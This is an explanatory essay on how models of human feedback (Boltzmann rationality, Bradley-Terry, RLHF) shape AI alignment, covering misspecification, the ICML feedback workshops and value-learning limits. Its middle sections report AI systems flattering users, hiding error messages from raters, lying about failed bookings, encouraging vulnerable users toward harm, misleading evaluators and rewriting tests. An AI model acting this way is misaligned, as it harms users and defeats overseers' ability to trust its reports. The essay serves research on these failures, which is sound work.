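# How models of human feedback bear on AI alignment, AI safety and cooperative AI

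## What a feedback model is and why a 2024 workshop asked about it

A feedback model is an assumption, usually a formula, about how a person's values produce the choices, ratings or actions that a learning system observes. Developers of AI systems need one because they cannot observe values directly. Much of what people want from a chatbot or a robot is hard to write down as a rule, so developers ask people which of two answers is better, or record a skilled person doing the task. A learning algorithm then uses this evidence to infer a reward function, which gives each possible output or action a numerical score for how good it is. Research on AI alignment, the effort to build systems that pursue what people want, relies heavily on this kind of inference. In July 2024, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was devoted to the feedback models behind it.

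The same behaviour can support different conclusions about values. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes people know all the relevant facts will infer that this person wanted a walk, while one that allows for ignorance can infer that they wanted a drink. The example comes from a 2017 essay by the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans on inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023) make the general point in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how the two relate.

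### The two standard formulas

Most work in the field makes that assumption in one of two closely related forms. The more general is Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how far it stretches by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. When a person compares two answers, the options are the two answers. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have done it. Even switching a robot off fits, since the person could have left it running, and so the robot can infer that stopping had a higher reward than whatever it was about to do. The chance that the person picks option c is then

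P(c) = exp(k · r(c)) / Σ exp(k · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. The number k is the rationality coefficient. (Many papers write it as β, a letter that also serves for the strength of optimisation in training, which is a different quantity.) At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and as k grows towards infinity the person always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains.

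With two options and k fixed at 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, an equivalence that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A has a reward 1 higher than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 predicts 88%, and no difference predicts an even split. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling every reward and halving k also gives exactly the same predictions, so comparisons alone are not enough to determine how rational a rater is. According to the survey, a researcher needs a reward function that is already known to estimate k.

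Both formulas assume that people's mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in reward widens. Neither allows for errors that consistently go in the same direction. If raters reliably favour the more confident of two equally accurate answers, the algorithm can fit that pattern only by rewarding confidence itself. In the same way, raters who favour answers that agree with them teach sycophancy.

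There are still good reasons to use Boltzmann rationality. Psychologists and economists used it before AI researchers did. Jeon and colleagues also showed that if we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, Boltzmann rationality is the distribution that adds the least further information. A wider margin gives a smaller k. One alternative is the random-utility model, common in marketing research, in which people pick the option with the highest value after random noise is added to each. Another uses the Boltzmann formula for 90% of a rater's answers and treats the other 10% as coin tosses. Neither has replaced Boltzmann rationality, and in May 2026 *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* still described it as the standard model, usually with one fixed coefficient for all the feedback.

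### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

These formulas have had the most practical effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, then take two steps.

In the first step they collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs and stands in for what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The user preferred the second answer. Given many such records, the algorithm looks for the reward model that makes the recorded preferences most probable, using the Bradley-Terry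 model to calculate the probabilities. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

In the second step the developers train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The quantity to maximise is

average learned reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model).

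The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old model's. Penalizing this divergence matters because people judged only a sample of outputs. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce outputs unlike any in that sample, for which the reward model's scores may be very unreliable.

This objective has an exact solution, which practical training only approximates. The ideal new model multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(β · r), where r is the output's learned reward and β = 1/τ, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. So β measures optimisation strength, meaning how far training pushes the system from its starting behaviour towards outputs with high learned reward. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their learned rewards differ by 1, the better-scoring output ends up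 about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 10. If that difference of 1 was an error in the reward model, the error alone produces these ratios.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Its derivation still uses Bradley-Terry, so its training formula makes the same assumption about people. RLHF has also become one stage among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), still under revision in September 2026, places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. Such a checker needs no model of a human rater, but it is little help in assessing tone or helpfulness, where developers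 still depend on human judgement.

### When the assumption is wrong

A feedback model usually has some unknown numbers, such as the rewards and the rationality coefficient, which the algorithm estimates from data. The model is misspecified if no values for those numbers describe how the feedback really arises. Unlike a shortage of data, misspecification can lead the algorithm to settle on a wrong answer even if it collects evidence indefinitely.

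Steinhardt and Evans illustrated this with an imaginary procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, with a penalty of 1, or relax, with no penalty. If she works, she later receives a reward R, less a tiny amount for lateness. After the deadline, the reward is gone. An algorithm is given the penalties and Alice's choice each day, and tries to infer R, which expresses how much she cares about finishing. Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

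A fully rational person would never do this. They would do a worthwhile task on the first day to avoid the penalty for lateness, and would never do a task that wasn't worthwhile. Real people often procrastinate, and psychologists and economists commonly explain it by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person shrinks the value of anything d days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). Suppose finishing is worth 2.5 to Alice and the reward arrives a day after the work. Working today then feels worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25, while working tomorrow feels worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same calculation each morning and keeps waiting until the last day, when she works because 0.25 is better than nothing.

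Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on Alice's record. One assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown size, a usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. The other allowed for the possibility that she was a hyperbolic discounter. After Alice had relaxed for six days, the first model gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task, meaning that R was smaller than the cost of the work. When she finally did the work, the model could fit the whole record only by treating her choices as very noisy, so its estimate jumped back to about where it had started, and nine days of observation had given it almost no information about her values. The second model never gave a high probability that she did not care.

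Alice is a constructed case, and her behaviour is the kind the second model allows for, so the comparison shows how the error arises but not how often it happens. Skalse and Abate write that the standard models of behaviour all amount to assuming that people act optimally with some noise, and that such models "will be misspecified in most situations". They also say that outside very narrow domains nobody can realistically build a model free of misspecification. If they are right, the useful thing to know about a feedback model is how much damage its particular errors do.

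### Reward hacking, misalignment and cooperative AI

One form the damage can take is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a learned or written reward without doing what that reward was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues describe language models that produce repetitive or overlong answers because the reward model scores them highly, though people judge them to be poor. Reward hacking can also happen without a learned reward, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts simple pass-or-fail checkers among the targets. For example, a coding system would be hacking such a checker if it made a faulty program pass its tests by recognising them.

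An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it serves want. Misalignment overlaps with reward hacking, since a system that chases a flawed score is often chasing something nobody wants. But reward hacking requires a score, and one can detect it by comparing the score with what it was supposed to track. A chatbot trained purely to imitate transcripts of pushy salespeople has no reward to hack, yet it would be misaligned because it would work against its customers. A padded answer that gets an undeservedly high score from a reward model is reward hacking, but on its own it is weak evidence of what the system would pursue in other settings.

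Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that work well with people and with other AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposed the field, starts from situations in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare", and says that cooperation depends on understanding, communication, commitments and institutions, among other things. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes the aim as making failures of cooperation rarer and less severe, whether between people and AI systems or among AI systems. Feedback models bear mainly on cooperation between people and AI systems, because two AI systems may bargain with each other without any human feedback. An AI that shares a task with a person has to work out what the person wants. This is the central difficulty in the assistance game, a model in which the AI and the person share a goal that only the person knows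 at the start.

### The workshop and its call for papers

The Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment met in Vienna on 26 July 2024. In their overview for ICML (2024), the seven organisers complained that methods such as RLHF rest on "highly questionable assumptions" about what feedback means, and that researchers keep reusing simplistic models without asking whether they suit the case. Their examples were the assumptions that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that they all give similar feedback and hold similar opinions. Each assumption appears in the formulas. Boltzmann rationality has choices follow reward except for random error, and standard RLHF fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, which treats disagreement between raters as noise.

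The organisers also wrote that the AI alignment literature had "mostly" neglected the role of these assumptions. The qualifier is fair, since Steinhardt and Evans had raised the problem seven years earlier and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examined whether people's biases could be learned from data. The workshop's stated goals were to bring different research communities together, discuss types of feedback and the shortcomings of existing models, and identify promising directions. Its ICML programme entry, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, mentions computational social choice, behavioural psychology and economics as fields the organisers hoped to draw in.

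The call for papers for ICML (2024) listed nine areas, the third of which was "Human-AI Alignment, AI Safety, Cooperative AI". AI safety is the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The other eight areas each have examples in brackets, such as "Bounded Rationality" after behavioural economics, but the third has none, and the call sets no specific problems in it. The organisers came closest to setting some in a mailing-list announcement that May, *CfP*, in which Sikchi (2024) gave three questions for the workshop as a whole: how to model human feedback, how to learn from diverse feedback, and how to ensure alignment "despite misspecified human models".

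A second workshop followed in Vancouver on 18 July 2025, and its overview repeated the first workshop's complaint and goals. The call for ICML (2025) kept alignment and safety, now listed as "Human-AI Alignment (AI Safety, ...)", but no longer included the words "Cooperative AI". Work with people remained on the list under robotics. The 2024 line that gave "Human-AI Collaboration" as its example became "Human-Robot Collaboration", with assistive robotics as the example. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* lists an invited talk on human-robot teams and posters on reward hacking and sycophancy.

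The 2025 call also added a line for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater in picking the better of two answers. This is far cheaper than paying people. *ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* (Kleine Buening, 2025) added a fourth question, on learning from such synthetic feedback, and changed "misspecified human models" to "misspecified feedback models". The new wording fits the added topic, because learning from an AI's ratings requires an assumption about how they relate to people's judgements, as well as one about how those judgements relate to what people want.

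## How a wrong feedback model leads to reward hacking and misalignment

Standard RLHF relies on raters who have no consistent bias, who can see what the AI did, and whose judgement the AI does not influence. When one of these conditions fails, training can reward the AI for something other than serving people well.

### When raters favour agreement

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the AI can either agree or give the correct answer. Raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives agreeing a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. This fits the raters' choices perfectly, so a developer who checked the reward model against them would find nothing wrong. The mistake is to treat the fitted reward as the value of the answer. If the correct answer is worth more to the user, a Boltzmann-rational rater would choose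 it more than half the time, at any rationality coefficient above zero.

Training then magnifies the tilt. At optimisation strength β, the ideal RLHF-trained model multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.405β), which is a factor of 1.5 for every unit of β. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the results are:

| Optimisation strength (β) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
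|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 77% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version for any set of answers. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. For a given prompt, ideal training changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z,

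where r is the learned reward and Z is the average of exp(β · r). Both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement goes with high learned reward, weighted exponentially, among the answers the model was already giving.

Because of the exponential weighting, the effects of light training (small β) are a poor guide to those of heavy training (large β). At small β, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correct ones, but at large β a few very high rewards can increase agreement even when the average is lower. Suppose every correct answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2 and the other 1% have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward, and training at β = 0.5 reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to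 29%. Training at β = 2 raises it from 30% to 67%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost vanishes if the starting model is so confident in the facts that it hardly ever agrees with a mistake. This protection weakens as β grows. Under the formula, with the raters from the first example, a model that begins by agreeing with mistakes 1% of the time reaches only 1.5% at β = 1, but 37% at β = 10.

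Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important reason, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

One experiment tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. The prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and the reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

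A further experiment tested whether this gap predicted behaviour. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This result is better evidence for the mechanism than the 30–40% figure is for how often it occurs, because the language model wrote those 128 answers to order and ordinary conversations may contain a different mix.

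Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from raising agreement above its starting rate. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the raters' tilt and keeps agreement at 30% for every β. They proved that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least. But it requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. Agreement is hard to detect because people often imply a view without stating it, and an answer can endorse a view through selective emphasis. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, training could exploit that flaw as well. The paper has no experiment on the penalty, but it cites work from 2024 in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

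### When raters cannot see what happened

Unbiased raters can still reward bad behaviour if they do not know about it. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan gave the example of a user who asks an AI to reserve a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees the reservation but not the hack, and gives a thumbs-up.

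Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this kind of case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees only a record of events, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers the record with the higher expected reward under that belief. The training method wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good the AI's behaviour looks, which can differ from how good it is. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

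Their definitions compare the policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best by the person's real values with the policy that looks best to the rater. The policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it appears to perform better and the rater overestimates it by more on average. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it by less on average but it actually performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

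The theorem applies when the same events always produce the same record. If the policy that looks best is not actually best, and the policy that is actually best does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because apparent performance equals real performance plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that looks best has higher apparent performance but lower real performance than the policy that is actually best, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

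In one worked example, an AI has installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can now stop or try to install a second program. Success brings the total to 11, and a visible failure brings it to −4. The AI can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping. A hidden failure brings the total to −5, because the user dislikes it even more than a visible one.

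Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no message thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped or hid a failure. The rater then values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is higher than the −4 for a logged failure. On average, an attempt with honest logging is worth 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Suppressing errors lowers the true value to 3 but raises the rater's estimate to 4.5, so training selects this behavior, which is called deceptive inflation.

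A more suspicious rater would fix this case. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure (1 in this example), training selects honest logging once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), or about 83%. But suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The AI ought to stop, which is worth 1, but to the rater it looks worth −4.4. An attempt with honest logging is worth −2.5 and looks it, so training selects an attempt that will probably fail over a silence that looks suspicious, which is called overjustification. A more trusting rater would not help, because suppressing errors would then look best. At this success rate, no level of suspicion leads training to select stopping.

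Lang and colleagues ran the installation case with a simulated rater, and the switch from hiding errors to logging them honestly came where the formula predicted. The case is deliberately small and its rater is more consistent than any person, but it shows that missing information is enough to cause the problem, even when the rater is neither biased nor careless.

### When the AI influences its raters

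In Dragan's second version of the restaurant example, the restaurant is still full, but the AI persuades the user to eat somewhere else without admitting that it could not get a table. The user again gives a thumbs-up. Standard feedback models treat a person's preferences as fixed before the AI acts, so they cannot distinguish satisfying a preference from changing it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. One of their four settings closely resembles Dragan's example. A user asks for a booking, the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and users tend to give bad ratings when they hear about it. The chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded,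 or to cast doubt on the trip with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

In a setting modelled on therapy, the researchers made just 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

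Countermeasures had mixed results. Safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The harmful behaviour also carried over to scenarios outside the chatbot's training, and often to different settings, which makes it stronger evidence of misalignment than a padded answer that exploits one reward model. Dragan argues that a capable model may well know that people do not want this behaviour, but training optimises for the feedback and makes no use of that knowledge. If people would object on finding out, the model gets a higher score by hiding the behaviour.

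The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the gameable ones to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The study therefore shows how a model can learn to behave if such users exist, but not how common they are. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge it and so cannot tailor its behaviour to that person.

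Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use real people. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice, and an evaluator with the story at hand had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers measured how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after RLHF:

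| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' own quick tests.

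These results now look much less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. They also found that the reward model was never given the story at all. Neither the language model nor the reward model had much chance of learning which answers were correct, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

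Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they truncated the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so truncation may not fully explain it. They did not repeat the human study. They also found truncated text in the programming task, but write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect there.

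Wen's team replied in the same post that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the story is a stand-in for people who have no time to check long documents. If so, the story experiments are evidence about a judge who cannot check the answer, which is close to the situation Lang and colleagues analysed. The experiments are poor evidence about RLHF in which the AI and its judge both have the relevant facts.

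### Thumbs-up data in deployed chatbots

The best-known case in a real product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

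According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

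The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in such a trial. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI described its fuller explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

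*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares moderate and aggressive training of a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies at the start, 2.0% after moderate training and 2.8% after aggressive training. Only the aggressively trained model began to say goodbye repeatedly. Users had often given Love reactions to messages such as "bye, sending love!", and the training method counted the reaction as a sign of a good reply.

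The developers of another production chatbot, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), had a similar problem. Their users typically clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. Users also tended to click it after a final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the reward model learned to score long answers above useful questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied by type of request, so a reward model could predict ratings from the request alone. A good model of this feedback would have to describe when users click as well as what they like. The developers stopped using these ratings as a direct training target and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

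### Reward hacking without a model of people

Some reward hacking is not caused by a wrong model of human feedback. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests that its program is supposed to pass, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes as exploiting the environment. The agent can do this because it has access to the checker. Developers could fix the problem by locking the test files, and a better theory of human judgement would not help. Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction. If a program meant to check correctness gives higher rewards to wrong answers, somebody specified it badly, whereas a reward model learned from people can favour wrong answers even when it reproduces their preferences accurately.

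The distinction can be less clear when an automatic test stands in for a person. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The checker was therefore a fairly accurate model of how hurried people judge code, but a poor measure of whether the code worked. Most automatic tests don't stand in for a person, so the rate at which agents cheat on them is weak evidence about whether better feedback models would make AI safer.

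## The value-learning argument for better human models

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that an AI can act on it. The case for better feedback models rests largely on an argument about value learning:

1. Nobody can write down everything that people want, so an AI has to learn its goals from people.
2. Behaviour reveals values only through a model of how people act.
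3. To do better than the people it learns from, an AI must separate their mistakes from their values.
4. Present models do this badly.
5. Better models would give more accurate values.

If all five claims hold, better models of people should make AI safer. The failures of RLHF support the claim that current models of people do badly. It is less clear that anyone can separate people's mistakes from their values, or that a more accurate model of people reliably leads to more accurate inferences about their values.

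### Separating mistakes from values

The AI alignment researcher Christiano made the task as easy as he could in a thought experiment called the "easy goal inference problem". An algorithm with unlimited computing power is given a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

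The table already predicts the person perfectly, so better prediction cannot help. An AI that acted on the table would imitate the person, mistakes included. If a doctor misses a disease in one patient in ten, a perfect copy of the doctor will miss it just as often. To do better, the AI needs a model of which decisions were mistakes, and Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Researchers usually judge a machine-learning model by how well it predicts, but two error models can predict the same behaviour and classify different parts of it as errors.

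Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what a person without flaws would do.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is partly one of logic. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The algorithm knows the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover R. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

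(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R behave identically in every situation. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They may prefer tea and choose what they like most, or they may prefer coffee and reliably choose what they like least. Observing more of their choices cannot show which explanation is true, yet a helpful AI should bring tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

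Other explanations also fit the person's behaviour. They may have no values, and a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, or they may value exactly what they do at each moment and so never make a mistake. If every reward function remains possible, no course of action is safe for the AI. Whatever it does, under some reward function it will lose at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour could lose under any reward function.

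Scientists often choose the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the programs are almost equally long and simplicity gives little reason to prefer either. The explanations with no values or no mistakes are also close to the shortest possible. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer because it must describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

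The conjecture is open to doubt. The shortest way to describe someone's behaviour may be to describe their values and biases first, in which case a search for short programs would find the realistic explanation early. But the opposite explanation would still be only two minus signs longer, and that small difference is a weak reason to reject it. Both explanations predict behaviour equally well, so the choice between them would matter little if the aim were prediction. But *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that the aim here is to find people's preferences in order to satisfy them.

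Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely. Observation alone cannot supply these. People must share some of them, because they routinely judge one another to be irrational and often agree on those judgements. Boltzmann rationality includes the assumption that people choose better options more often, provided the rationality coefficient is positive. This rules out the coffee lover who always picks tea. But Boltzmann rationality also treats every consistent mistake as a preference. The model that made sense of Alice's procrastination allowed for one such mistake, impatience. For the value-learning argument, a "better" model therefore has to do more than predict behaviour well.

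### Whether better models give more accurate values

Even if researchers agree on their normative assumptions and build a nearly correct human model, some error will remain. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much that error can distort the inferred reward. They proved two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging.

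The discouraging theorem covers any task with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any model, any record of actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation, but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible, even though the recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record. This hardly affects their behaviour overall, but it changes all the evidence that the algorithm uses.

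Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, and their encouraging theorem excludes them by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward changes, the log-probability of each action must rise to a single peak and then fall, with a curvature of at least c. For example, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, a still higher reward must not send them back to vanilla. Under this assumption,

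average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model,

where the model's error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones. With c = 0.5 and a model error of 0.01, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.04. Halving the model's error halves this ceiling, although the actual error need not fall with every improvement. The assumption can also fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it does.

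They then ran a test in which ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then used an algorithm to infer the pad's position from the program's actions. At first the algorithm modelled the player as near-perfect. As the researchers mixed more of the real human behaviour into this model, the estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate.

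This test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and every change moved the model straight towards the truth. In practice, researchers might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which tried many models of bias from psychology, provides some broader evidence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the study found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the models less wrong can reduce those errors.

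Skalse and Abate's own results are much less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if a standard model has the wrong discount factor, even by a tiny amount, the error in the reward it infers cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The discount factor is the value a person places on a reward one step away, as a fraction of its value now. Error is measured from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse, and Skalse and Abate consider 0.5 very large. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so researchers are unlikely to get the factor exactly right.

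The problem arises because some rewards have no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but a large effect at another. Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty is worth 900 on entry, so the two cancel. An algorithm that assumes 0.90 therefore cannot determine whether the person's values include this pair, and might include it in the reward it infers. But if the person's real factor is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 on entry, and entering the room has a net value of -10. This could outweigh everything else in the inferred reward. If the reward and penalty can be any size, even a tiny error in the discount factor could be unsafe.

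Hong and colleagues seem to have proved the opposite. They showed that if the person's discount factor is g and the model assumes h, then

error in the model ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |g − h| / ((1 − g)(1 − h)),

so the ceiling on the reward error shrinks in proportion to the mistake. Both results can be true because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity and a single reward function that fits the data best, which excludes payments that leave no trace in behaviour. They then limit the average error. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and ask for a guarantee that covers them all.

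The two teams also measure errors in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the numbers that define the true and inferred reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be large even when both functions favour the same behaviour, since multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which behaviour is best. They add that the distance can be tiny when the inferred function is completely wrong, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but make opposite actions best.

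Even where Hong and colleagues' ceiling applies, it can be too high to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a model error of up to 8.9. A model that gives all four actions equal probability, when the person always takes the same one, has an error of only 1.4.

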